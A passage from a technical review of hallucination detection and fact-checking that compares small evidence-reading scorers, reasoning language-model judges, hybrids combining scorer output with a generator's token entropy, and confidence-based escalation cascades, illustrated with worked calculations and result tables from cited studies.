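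The one-word version did about as well as the scoring head, or slightly better. This is consistent with the two readouts being nearly the same mathematically. But the one-word version was also trained to write correct solutions, which improved its checking.

The version that wrote out its reasoning did clearly better than both. With 9 billion parameters, it chose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model from 2023, and raised the share of school mathematics problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. It also beat the scoring head on problems harder than those it was trained on, reaching 56.1% against 53.0% in college mathematics when choosing among 32 solutions, and 53.5% against 50.0% in abstract algebra.

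One example illustrates the advantage. A problem says that two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution misses the word "each" and gives $8 as the price of the pair. The scorer rated this solution 0.999, while the judge calculated that the pair should cost $16 and rated the solution 0.0015. Redoing the calculation exposes this kind of error, which a single pass can easily miss in an otherwise fluent solution.

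Zhang and colleagues gave each checker the same number of solutions, whereas Montgomery and colleagues gave each system the same amount of compute. This accounts for much of their apparent disagreement. On a set of competition problems, the reasoning judge needed only 5 solutions to match what the scorer achieved with 32. But the judge wrote 32 checks of each solution, 160 in all, while the scorer wrote none. Unless generating a solution takes much more compute than writing a check, the scorer reaches that level with less compute. The judge's advantage did not depend entirely on repeated checks, since it beat the scorer on the college mathematics questions with a single written check per solution.

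The experiment also shows that training the judge helps. Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to judge with 32 votes, did worse than the much weaker Gemma judges trained for the task.

### What carries over to factual claims

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong solutions tend to give many different answers while correct ones agree. Agreement is weaker evidence in fact-checking, because a claim has only two or three possible verdicts and many wrong attempts reach the same one. This probably explains why the vote did so much better than the scorer on AIME and so much worse on numerical claims. On GPQA, where each question has a few fixed options, the two did almost equally well.

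When a mistake is likely to be popular, averaging the scores for each verdict is safer than adding them. The claim about the Republican platform drew nine verdicts of "conflicting" and one of "true", which was correct. If the correct verdict scored 0.9, weighted self-consistency would choose it only if the other nine averaged less than 0.1, because it adds their scores. Pessimistic verification, which is based on the average score, would choose it if they averaged less than about 0.44. Neither method seems to have been tried on factual claims in the form that Montgomery and colleagues used, although R2VC's calibrator and the pooled word-counting scorer are closely related.

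Search also changes the share of compute that a scorer saves. In the mathematics test, two written checks used about three times as much compute as a solution, so replacing them with a scorer allowed four times as many solutions on the same budget. If each candidate also needed its own web search and so took ten times as much compute, the same replacement would allow only 1.3 times as many candidates, and a careful judge would add relatively little to the total. R2VC avoids this by searching once for all 16 candidates, each only about 64 tokens long. A judge that wrote ten times as much about each candidate would use almost the whole budget, which strongly favours the scorer.

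A mistake in a shared search affects every candidate answer. For questions that need several facts, *STEC* (2026) runs several searches and gathers evidence for each candidate from all of them before a model checks that answer. A single bad search is then less likely to decide the result, but the system has to run more searches.

Any checker may also become less useful as generative models improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Judges recognised mistakes less often when a stronger model had written the answer. In some conditions, including some where strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o was no more useful as a judge than a 7-billion-parameter model, because neither improved the results much. The study tested judges, not scorers, but scorers also face the problem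 that a strong model's errors look more like correct answers.

They also found that the performance gap between two Gemma 2 models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, shrank by about three quarters when GPT-4o filtered the models' answers. A small model with a good checker can come close to a larger one with the same checker, mainly because the smaller model's mistakes are easier to catch.

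A small scorer frees compute, but generating more candidates may not be the best use of it in fact-checking. Candidates that share the same evidence tend to repeat the same errors, and R2VC gained less than two points when it went from one candidate to eight. Better evidence added about as much on FEVER, but twelve points on HoVer, where claims need evidence from several pages. For such claims, it is probably better to improve the search before using spare compute on more candidates.

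## Averaging a scorer's output with the generative model's own uncertainty

A scorer has little basis for judging a claim if the search for evidence fails. When a language model wrote the claim, the model's own uncertainty provides a second signal, because models tend to be less certain of answers they have made up. Measuring that uncertainty requires no search, so it should go wrong for different reasons than a scorer does, and combining the two might cancel out some of their errors.

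### The two signals

Researchers mainly measure a generative model's uncertainty by token entropy or by disagreement between samples. Entropy describes how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose someone asks who played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 film about the Grinch. If the model gives one surname a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If it spreads its probability evenly over four surnames, the entropy is 1.39. The uncertainty score is the average entropy over all the tokens in the answer. To measure disagreement, the checker has the model answer the question several more times. If two of five new answers name a different actress, the disagreement is 0.4.

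Entropy can be high just because an answer has many possible wordings. In an example from Su and colleagues, a model correctly answered that Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation, then added a sentence about the band's history. Many other sentences would have fitted there, so the entropy was high and the checker flagged a correct answer. The opposite error, low entropy on a false answer, is probably more serious. A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it confidently every time. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies such errors as a weakness of methods that rely on a model's internal signals.

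These methods also need access to the model that wrote the claim. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) rules out sampling for claims whose original prompt and full text are unavailable. A company can use sampling to check its own chatbot's claims, but not a sentence from a newspaper.

Evidence-based checkers fail when the search fails to find relevant evidence. In another of Su and colleagues' examples, a judge flagged "Taylor Momsen", the correct answer to a question about Cindy Lou Who, when the search found nothing about her. The judge accepted the answer once the search found a relevant passage.

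### Averaging and falling back

The simplest hybrid rescales both signals so that a higher number means the claim is more likely to be false, then takes a weighted average:

hybrid score = λ × uncertainty score + (1 − λ) × evidence score

With λ at 0.5, the scorer's output and the generative model's uncertainty count equally. Suppose the model gives a correct answer about Taylor Momsen with an uncertainty score of 0.1, while the scorer has no useful passage and gives 0.6. The average is 0.35, so a checker with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the answer. But averaging can also make the checker accept a false answer. If the model's uncertainty is 0.1 and the scorer gives 0.8 because it has a passage that refutes the answer, the average is 0.45, which is still below the threshold.

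Su and colleagues' second design avoids this by using uncertainty only when there is no relevant evidence:

1. A judge searches for evidence and labels the claim supported, contradicted or "not enough information".
2. If the label is "supported" or "contradicted", it becomes the verdict.
3. If the label is "not enough information", the checker ignores the judge and uses the uncertainty score.

### How UniFact compares the methods

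In December 2025, Su and colleagues tested both designs in a framework called UniFact. It has a model generate a new answer to each question and records the model's internal signals along with the text. FEVER doesn't work for this comparison because people wrote its claims, so there is no model whose uncertainty one could measure.

Two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, each answered 500 questions from each of six sets, using at most 30 tokens per answer. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, labelled each answer right or wrong after reading the reference answer and reference passages. Four undergraduates checked 1,602 of these labels, leaving out refusals, and agreed with 97.4% of the "wrong" labels and 99.0% of the "right" ones.

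Su and colleagues then ran 17 checkers on the same answers without showing them the references. Thirteen used signals from the generating model, mostly measures of uncertainty. Each of the other four read three Wikipedia passages of about 100 words, which it found by matching words. Two were scorers based on BERT, an encoder with 110 million parameters, and two were judges using Qwen2.5-32B. In each pair, one searched with the question alone and the other with the question and the answer.

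The scorers had advantages over the judges. They had learned from answers to other questions, labelled by the same Qwen2.5-32B, whereas the judges had only a prompt and had to reply with a number and no reasoning. The judges also had to count anything missing from the passages as a hallucination, which penalises correct answers whenever the search fails to find support for them. Using related models to answer, judge and label is another risk, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The reference answers probably limited this effect on the labels.

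### Whether hybrids win consistently

Su and colleagues conclude that hybrids "consistently and significantly outperform all individual approaches". The five hybrids they tested were four equal averages and the fallback. The table gives the AUC of the best single method and the best hybrid for each set of questions. Bridge questions are multi-hop questions like DiVA's question about the Rialto, and comparison questions ask, for example, which of two bands formed first.

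| Questions | Llama, best single | Llama, best hybrid | Qwen, best single | Qwen, best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki, bridge | 0.699 | 0.727 | 0.721 | 0.724 |
| 2Wiki, comparison | 0.781 | 0.818 | 0.745 | 0.729 |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 0.754 | 0.799 | 0.769 | 0.823 |
| NQ | 0.763 | 0.822 | 0.747 | 0.803 |
| PopQA | 0.826 | 0.855 | 0.813 | 0.810 |
| TriviaQA | 0.767 | 0.825 | 0.812 | 0.860 |

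The best hybrid leads in ten of the twelve comparisons, by up to 0.059, and trails in the other two. With 500 questions, an AUC of about 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

The winners in the table are identified from the results, but anyone building a checker has to choose a method beforehand. The fallback is the best choice on that basis, with an average AUC of 0.758 over the twelve comparisons, against 0.690 for the best single method, the BERT scorer that searches with question and answer. It still lost to the best single method in five comparisons.

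The equal averages are less reliable. Across 48 cases (four averages in each of twelve comparisons), the average did better than both of its parts in 26, tied with the better part in one, and did worse than the better part in 21. For instance, on Llama's answers to the 2Wiki comparison questions, entropy alone had an AUC of 0.765, but averaging it with the judge's score lowered this to 0.690.

The combination of BERT and entropy is the most relevant to choosing between a hybrid and a larger model. Its average AUC was 0.735, against 0.651 for the better of the two 32-billion-parameter judges, and it won seven of the twelve comparisons. But here a trained scorer beat an untrained 2024 judge with a poor prompt, which is only weak evidence of how a current judge would do.

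The judge's prompt may also explain some of the fallback's success. On Llama's answers to PopQA questions, the judge had an AUC of 0.487 and entropy, the paper's example of a fallback signal, had 0.585, yet the fallback reached 0.809. The fallback lets the judge answer "not enough information", which the original prompt didn't allow. That change could have helped a good deal even with a weak second signal.

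### Measuring how different the errors are

Su and colleagues use three measures of how well two checkers complement each other. Suppose checkers A and B judge the same ten answers. Both are right on four, only A is right on three, only B on two, and both are wrong on one. A is therefore right on seven and B on six.

- The complementarity score is the share of answers on which exactly one checker is right: (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5.
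- The synergy gain is the improvement over the better checker if an oracle always picked the right one: 9/10 − 7/10 = 0.2.
- The error correction rate is how often one checker is right when the other is wrong, averaged over both directions. B is right on two of A's three errors and A on three of B's four, so the rate is (0.67 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.71.

The next table gives the averages over all pairs of each type.

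| Pairs of methods | Complementarity score | Synergy gain | Error correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the generating model's signals | 0.315 | 0.118 | 0.503 |
| Both use evidence | 0.379 | 0.102 | 0.496 |
| One of each | 0.428 | 0.144 | 0.634 |

Mixed pairs score highest on all three measures, partly because each family contains near-duplicates. Four of the thirteen methods that use the generating model's signals are versions of SelfCheckGPT, and the four evidence-based methods are two checkers, each run with two search queries.

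All three measures also depend on how accurate the checkers are. The complementarity score equals twice the synergy gain plus the difference in accuracy. In the example, that is 2 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. The average difference in accuracy for the mixed pairs is therefore 0.428 − 2 × 0.144 = 0.14, so about a third of their complementarity score comes from one checker being better than the other. If two checkers' errors are independent, the error correction rate equals their average accuracy, so it rises when the checkers improve even if their errors don't become more different.

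The figures still support the main finding after allowing for accuracy. In a pair with the mixed pairs' average values, both methods would be wrong on the same 11.5% of answers, compared with 10.3% if their errors were independent. When both methods use the generating model's signals, the figures are about 15% and 9%. This calculation is rough because it treats averages as if they described one pair, but it suggests that the two methods in a mixed pair make nearly independent errors.

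The synergy gain overstates what averaging can achieve because the oracle uses the correct answers to choose between the checkers. In the example, A and B disagree on five answers, and the oracle gets all five right. Choosing between A and B by coin toss would get 2.5 of the five right on average, for a total of 6.5, which is worse than using A alone. A real combination can use only the two scores, and it must get at least four of the five right to beat A.

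### When an equal average helps

How good the weaker signal must be depends on how strongly the two are correlated. Let a signal's separation be the distance between its average score for wrong answers and its average score for right ones, measured in standard deviations. Call the better signal's separation a, the weaker one's b, and the correlation between the two signals r, measured among right answers and wrong answers separately. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the equal average has a separation of:

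(a + b) / √(2(1 + r))

It therefore beats the better signal only if:

b / a > √(2(1 + r)) − 1

If the two signals are uncorrelated, averaging them improves on the better signal alone only when the weaker one has at least 41% of the better one's separation. That threshold rises to 73% at a correlation of 0.5, and averaging can never help when the correlation is perfect. If the better signal has an AUC of 0.75, the weaker one must have an AUC above 0.61 when they are uncorrelated, or above 0.69 when their correlation is 0.5. Averaging two uncorrelated signals that both have an AUC of 0.75 would give an AUC of 0.83.

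Su and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When the two parts had AUCs within 0.05 of each other, the average beat both in 13 of 17 cases. Three of the four failures were on bridge questions answered by Qwen, where neither part did better than chance. When the AUCs were further apart, the average beat both in only 13 of 31 cases.

Mi and colleagues averaged the outputs of pairs of detectors based on the generating model's internal signals, with mixed results. On one dataset, averaging detectors with macro F1 scores of 72.3 and 70.9 gave 75.2. On another, averaging detectors with scores of 71.0 and 61.9 gave only 63.7. But in one case, averaging a detector that scored 65.7 with one that scored only 41.0 gave 67.9. A low F1 therefore doesn't always mean that a signal is useless, because its threshold may just be badly placed.

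Different kinds of model can still make highly correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the commercial scorer Jev with three language-model judges at grading texts against written criteria. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the judges' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Even a modest correlation removes much of the benefit of extra opinions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21 provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which matches the usual formula, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21). The models in these two comparisons all read the same text. A scorer that reads evidence and a measure of the generator's entropy use different information, so there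 is more reason to expect their errors to differ.

### A diffusion model as the second signal

*The Energy of Falsehood* (Gautam, Talreja and Jha, 2026) tests a generative signal that doesn't need access to the model that wrote the claim. The researchers trained a diffusion model on 20,000 true FEVER claims. To check a claim, the system adds noise to it and has the diffusion model reconstruct it. A true claim should keep its meaning, while a false one should change towards something true. For example, a claim that the Roman Empire fell in 2020 might come back with the year 476. An NLI model then compares the claim with its reconstruction, and the probability of a contradiction is the claim's "semantic energy".

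The other signal is the output of a small NLI model that compares the claim with the sentence "This is a true statement". Neither signal uses evidence. The table gives the AUC on 1,000 claims from each dataset, half true and half false.

| Method | FEVER | HoVer |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model alone | 0.710 | 0.525 |
| Semantic energy alone | 0.640 | 0.566 |
| Equal average | 0.725 | 0.566 |

On FEVER, the average scored 0.015 higher than the NLI model and 0.085 higher than semantic energy. On HoVer, it was no better than semantic energy, and a simpler measure of how far the reconstruction had moved scored 0.589, higher than the average or either signal alone. The separation formula explains this difference. On FEVER, the weaker signal has about 65% of the stronger one's separation, which is enough for an equal average to help if the two are weakly correlated. On HoVer, it has about 38%, which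 is too little even if they are uncorrelated.

The gain on FEVER is also uncertain. Gautam and colleagues report p = 0.007 from a paired t-test and say their results come from three runs. But with three pairs, their t value of 3.87 would give p of about 0.06. They didn't compare the system with a language-model judge of any size, so the result shows only that combining two weak signals can work slightly better than using one.

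The result also depended on the weights. Giving semantic energy three quarters of the weight lowered the AUC on FEVER to 0.698, below that of the NLI model alone.

### Learning the weights

If one signal is much better than the other, labelled examples can be used to set their weights. When the signals are uncorrelated and have equal spread, the best weights are proportional to their separations, so a weak signal still helps a little instead of making the result worse. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) found that the ranking of individual uncertainty measures depended on the dataset and model, so weights chosen for one system may not suit another. Dixit and Pandey's calibrator for R2VC is a learned combination of this kind.

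Learning the weights may not take many labels. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained classifiers to combine several uncertainty measures for answers from two GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models. The best combination beat the best single measure in 30 of 32 settings, and gains appeared with as few as 100 labelled answers. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another of the same kind, a combination still won in 23 of 28 settings. None of their combinations included a scorer that reads evidence.

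The weight can also vary from claim to claim. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used the scorer AlignScore to estimate the probability that the evidence supports an answer. They used that probability to weight two uncertainty measures, one for answers based on the evidence and one for answers from the model's memory. The method is a gradual version of Su and colleagues' fallback, and it was less accurate when a yes-or-no decision replaced the probability.

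Fadeeva and colleagues also show why the two measures need a common scale. On short answers by four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, a mixture of the raw measures did worse than the best single measure for every model. They then used labelled answers to convert each measure into the probability that an answer was right. The mixture of these probabilities beat the best single measure for all four models, by 0.002 to 0.029 in area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a checker finds false answers without flagging true ones.

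Kaman (2026), in *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion*, varies the weights without any training by counting each signal as a number of observations for and against a statement. The generating model's confidence over eleven versions of its answer counts as eleven observations. A scorer's reading of the source counts as up to ten, but the probability it gives to "neutral" adds nothing. The final probability is:

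(observations for + 1) / (all observations + 2)

Suppose the model's confidence counts as 8.8 observations for a statement and 2.2 against, which makes its probability 0.75. If the source hardly mentions the subject, the scorer might add only 0.5 on each side, and the probability falls only slightly, to 0.74. If it clearly contradicts the statement, the scorer might add 9.5 against, and the probability falls to 0.44.

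Kaman tested this method on answers by three 2023 models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, adding the consistency between samples as a third signal. The task was to find wrong links between words, such as a link between a fire and the people who supposedly put it out. The scorer had an AUC of 0.767, and the other two signals had AUCs of 0.664 and 0.725. A plain average of the three reached 0.787, the counting method 0.793 and a classifier trained on labels 0.802, so most of the gain came from averaging. But on questions answered from a short passage, the scorer alone beat the counting method by 0.015 to 0.030, probably because the evidence was already in the passage and easy to read.

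The extra signals were also slow to compute. On two older graphics chips, generating and scoring an answer with its ten resamples took 65 to 125 seconds, while the scorer took about 9. Token entropy takes almost no extra computation if the system records the probabilities as it writes the answer, so it is the more practical signal to add to a small scorer.

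## A cheap scorer decides most claims and a large judge sees the rest

Averaging two signals means computing both of them for every claim, while escalation calls the large judge for only some claims. The judge can do one of two jobs:

- Rechecking: the scorer passes on the claims it is unsure about, and the judge's verdict replaces the scorer's.
- Explaining: the scorer passes on the claims it has flagged as unsupported, and the judge writes the reasons. The scorer's verdict stands.

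Only rechecking can make the verdicts more accurate. Explaining gives people a reason when the checker rejects a claim.

### What escalation costs and when it beats the judge

The scorer reads every claim and the judge reads only the escalated ones, so the average cost is:

cost per claim = scorer's cost + escalated share × judge's cost

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, paid $0.044 per 1,000 judgments for the scorer Jev and $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra. If Jev scores 1,000 claims and 15% of them also go to GPT-6 Astra, the total cost is 0.044 + 0.15 × 12.18 = $1.87, which is 85% less than sending them all to GPT-6 Astra. Jev accounts for only about $0.04 of that total.

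In practice, the run usually takes a little longer, because the claims a scorer is unsure of also take a judge longer. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, sent a judge the 24% of cases their scorer was least sure of, and the whole run took 540 seconds. When they sent the same number of cases chosen at random, it took 361 seconds.

The accuracy of a rechecking system is a weighted average:

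accuracy = kept share × scorer's accuracy on kept claims + escalated share × judge's accuracy on escalated claims

Suppose the scorer sends 15% of claims to the judge and decides the rest itself. If the scorer is right on 92% of the claims it decides and the judge is right on 80% of the claims it receives, their combined accuracy is 0.85 × 92% + 0.15 × 80% = 90.2%.

A judge working alone would also get 80% on those harder claims, so they cancel out of the comparison. Only the kept claims make a difference:

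gain over the judge = kept share × (scorer's accuracy on kept claims − judge's accuracy on kept claims)

If the judge would be 94% accurate on the claims the scorer keeps, its overall accuracy is 91.9%, and escalation is 1.7 points less accurate than the judge alone. If the judge would be only 91% accurate on those claims, escalation is about 0.9 points more accurate. Escalation saves money, but it is more accurate than the judge alone only if the scorer is more accurate than the judge on the claims it keeps.

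This condition is hard to meet. A scorer keeps the claims it finds easy, and a large judge usually finds them easy too.

Ideally, a checker would escalate the claims on which the judge is most likely to do better than the scorer, but the usual rule uses only the scorer's confidence. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) defines this rule as accepting the answer of the first model whose highest predicted probability passes a threshold. If the scorer gives a claim a 0.07 probability of being supported, it is 93% confident that the claim is unsupported, so with a threshold of 0.9 its verdict stands. The rule needs no further training, but it doesn't account for how well the judge would do, so some of the escalated claims may be just as hard for the judge.

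### Tests on factual claims

Li and colleagues tested the rule on 3,000 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark that provides evidence, one correct answer and one hallucinated answer for each question. Jev classified 87.3% of the answers correctly, and GPT-6 Astra, run at low reasoning effort and without explanations, classified 88.4% correctly. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, Jev sent 17% of the answers to GPT-6, and the pair reached 99.8% of GPT-6's accuracy for 20% of its fee. With a threshold of 0.99, the pair matched GPT-6's accuracy for 34% of its fee.

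Faulty labels caused many of the apparent errors. After a researcher rechecked the disputed cases in a sample of 240 answers, Jev's accuracy was 95.8% and GPT-6's was 98.3%. Escalating 11% of the sample was enough to match GPT-6's accuracy at 13% of its cost. Li and colleagues chose the escalation thresholds by trying several on the same answers, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

They also give the figures needed to check the accuracy condition, though for a set that combines the 3,000 HaluEval answers with 1,850 preference pairs, in which a judge picks the better of two responses.

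| Jev's confidence | Items | Jev (% right) | GPT-6 Astra (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more (kept) | 3,744 | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| Below 0.9 (escalated) | 1,106 | 67.7 | 75.0 |

The formula gives 90.2% for escalation and 90.0% for GPT-6 alone. Jev meets the condition by 0.3 points, but the resulting difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance. The pair was effectively as accurate as GPT-6 for a third of the fee.

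The second opinion may not require a large judge. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) sent uncertain cases from one scorer to another. For each type of error, the most accurate scorer went first and passed its least confident cases to the second-best, which could pass some on to a third. The table compares the balanced accuracy of this method with that of GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which gave a verdict without an explanation.

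| Type of error | Best single scorer | Scorers in sequence | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| Invents or overstates facts | 82.7 | 84.6 | 82.0 |
| Conflicts with the supplied text, or lacks support in it | 82.7 | 84.6 | 82.6 |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3 | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| Breaks the instructions | 71.1 | 71.8 | 78.9 |

On the three factual types, the scorers did as well as GPT-6 Sol or better, at 1% to 3% of its cost. A large judge justified its higher cost only for errors of logic and instruction-following. Liu and colleagues chose the share of cases to send to the large judge using the same data they tested on, but choosing it on separate data lowered the results by at most about half a point.

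At least one of these cheap scorers is not small. Perplexity's Decider was the best single scorer on four of the five types, and Rao and Callison-Burch describe version 1.1 as a fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters.

Rao and Callison-Burch found less benefit when they used escalation to grade texts against written criteria. With thresholds chosen on separate data, Jev followed by a low-priced language-model judge did worse than the best single judge on six of nine datasets, and its largest gain was 1.5 points. On seven of the nine, escalation could still match the best language-model judge for less than half its cost. The judges shared most of Jev's confident errors, so there were few cases that only Jev got right.

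When two models make different errors, the pair can beat either one alone. On the chat questions of RewardBench, a set of preference pairs, Xu and colleagues' scorer got 95.8% and their judge got 95.5%. Sending the scorer's least certain cases (42.5% of all cases in RewardBench) to the judge raised the chat result to 98.3%.

### A judge that reads only the flagged claims

In 2024, researchers proposed having a small classifier flag hallucinated sentences and GPT-4 Turbo explain why each flagged sentence was a hallucination. They called GPT-4 Turbo a "constrained reasoner" because it had to accept the classifier's flag as given. Since most sentences are usually sound, few would need an explanation, and the average delay would stay short.

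Some flags are wrong. When asked to explain why an accurate sentence was false, GPT-4 Turbo often wrote an explanation that showed the sentence was true. A user would then see a warning and an explanation that contradicts it.

The researchers tried two ways of catching these contradictions. The first let GPT-4 Turbo answer "UNKNOWN" if it could not explain the flag, but it did so for only 8% to 42% of the contradictory explanations, depending on the dataset. The second made it choose from a list of error types, including one for sentences that were not hallucinations. It chose that type for at least 99.7% of the contradictions. After the researchers removed the explanations marked this way, only about 0.1% to 1% of the rest contradicted the flag.

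When the two models disagree, this design withholds the explanation or uses the case to improve the classifier. GPT-4 Turbo's objections were fairly good evidence that a flag was a false alarm. They were correct 99% of the time on FEVER claims and 76% on a set of summaries. If the model could overturn flags, the design would become a form of rechecking, but about a quarter of the flags it overturned on the summaries would have been real hallucinations. These percentages depend on the mix of examples, because the researchers did not use a real classifier. They took accurate and hallucinated texts from four datasets and treated all of them as flagged.

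*MAM-AI* (2026) describes an audit of 2,989 answers from a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, in which the judge does overturn flags. The first checker, Lynx, has 70 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning, so it is a judge rather than a scorer. It caught nearly all hallucinations, but only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct, partly because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. GPT-5 then checked each flagged answer and kept the flag only if the answer contained a contradiction or an unsupported addition.

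Rechecking only the flagged responses works if most of the first checker's errors are false alarms. If most are missed hallucinations, the second judge never sees most of the errors. When Liu and colleagues checked responses against a supplied text, the Decider wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound responses and missed 31.5% of those with hallucinations, or roughly 55 false alarms and 297 misses. Even a perfect judge that reread every flagged response could correct only about 16% of the Decider's errors.

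On HaluEval, by contrast, Jev caught about as many hallucinated answers as GPT-6 (80.1% against 79.6%) but accepted fewer of the correct ones (94.4% against 97.1%). A judge that reread the answers Jev flagged could make up the whole difference.

### Choosing a threshold and guaranteeing the result

Setting a confidence threshold, like setting a verdict threshold, takes labelled claims from the intended use. Li and colleagues compared two rules for choosing it. The simple rule takes the cheapest threshold at which the pair loses no more than two points to the judge on the labelled sample. The cautious rule takes the cheapest threshold at which even a pessimistic estimate of the loss stays within two points:

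average difference − 1.645 × standard deviation / √n ≥ −0.02

The difference for each claim is 1 if only the pair is right, −1 if only the judge is right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the pair gets two claims wrong that the judge gets right in a sample of 100, and on each of the other 98 both are right or both are wrong. The average difference is −0.02, which passes the simple rule. The standard deviation is 0.14, so the pessimistic estimate is a loss of 4.3 points, which fails the cautious rule.

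In simulations on preference pairs, thresholds from the simple rule lost more than two points on new data 40% to 50% of the time. With about 100 labels, thresholds from the cautious rule did so about 5% of the time.

Li and colleagues then tested the cautious rule live on 570 new preference pairs, where Jev was much less accurate than GPT-6 (76.1% against 90.2%). The rule set strict thresholds that sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but cost only a quarter less than using GPT-6 alone.

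Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, provide a formal guarantee. Their system may also abstain, and the guarantee covers only the cases it decides. The user sets a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and an accepted risk of missing it, such as 10%. The procedure then sets each model's threshold:

1. Collect cases with human verdicts. Jung and colleagues used about 500.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count the model's errors among the cases it keeps.
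3. Calculate an upper limit for the true error rate. If 20 of 200 kept cases are wrong, the observed rate is 10%, but with a 10% risk the upper limit is about 13%.
4. Lower the threshold in small steps, and stop before the upper limit exceeds the allowed error rate.

They applied this procedure to Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, with each model passing uncertain cases to the next. All three models are generative and the task was preference judging, but the procedure works with any confidence score that tends to be higher when the verdict is right, so a fact-checking scorer could use it too.

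| | Chatbot conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Target agreement with people | 85% | 90% |
| Cases the system decided | 63.2% | 55.7% |
| Decided cases that needed GPT-4 Turbo | 17.5% | 43.5% |
| Runs that met the target | 91.0% | 90.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo alone agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot cases, so the system reached 85% agreement largely by leaving out the hard ones. A fact-checker that leaves out hard claims in the same way needs people to handle more than a third of the claims.

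To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues prompted each model five times, with examples from different annotators, and averaged the results. This made the whole system 2.85 times as expensive as asking GPT-4 Turbo once per case. With a single prompt per model, the system cost 34% less than GPT-4 Turbo and decided 60.9% of the chatbot cases.

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. In one test, Jung and colleagues set the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applied them to answers from others, and the system still met its target more than 90% of the time. This was a fairly mild change, because all the conversations came from the same website. A new subject or a new kind of error could invalidate the thresholds without warning.

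### When the scorer is confidently wrong

Escalation corrects only the errors that a scorer makes with low confidence. If the scorer gives a false claim a 0.97 probability of being supported, the claim passes the threshold and the judge never receives it.

Such errors are more likely on unfamiliar text. A scorer's probability depends on how far a text lies from the boundary between its two classes, and a text unlike the training data can land far on the wrong side. Suppose that on a new kind of text the scorer still escalates 15% of claims but is right on only 70% of those it keeps. Even with a perfect judge, the pair's accuracy would be 0.85 × 70% + 15% = 74.5%.

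Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, found a blind spot of this kind. They tested HHEM, a scorer with 184 million parameters, on summaries of customer-support conversations from the travel company Expedia. GPT-4o had added outside information to the sentences, such as a comparison of a booking's price with that of a new iPhone. When every sentence contained such an addition, GPT-4's average rating fell from 4.90 to 1.29 on a five-point scale, while HHEM's rescaled score fell only from 4.25 to 3.27. If HHEM had screened these summaries first, many would never have reached the judge.

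Fine-tuning on similar synthetic examples lowered HHEM's score for these summaries to 1.08. Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024), in *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, also found it useful to add a small amount of a company's own data to public training sets. They worked with customer-service conversations from four large brands.

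Sometimes the judge is little better than the scorer. Li and colleagues tested the models on 200 general responses, mostly longer than the HaluEval answers, without giving them evidence. Jev was right on 53.5% with an average confidence of 0.91, and GPT-5.4 was right on 56.0% with an average of 0.96. Jev's confidence was no higher on its correct verdicts than on its errors, so no confidence threshold could have helped. For claims like these, a checker needs to search for evidence first.

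Xu and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar text directly. Their scorer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, estimates how far a case lies from its training examples and sends the most distant cases to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of preference pairs in which the wrong answer is sometimes written more elaborately than the right one.

| Share sent to the judge | Most unfamiliar cases | Same number at random |
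|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 |

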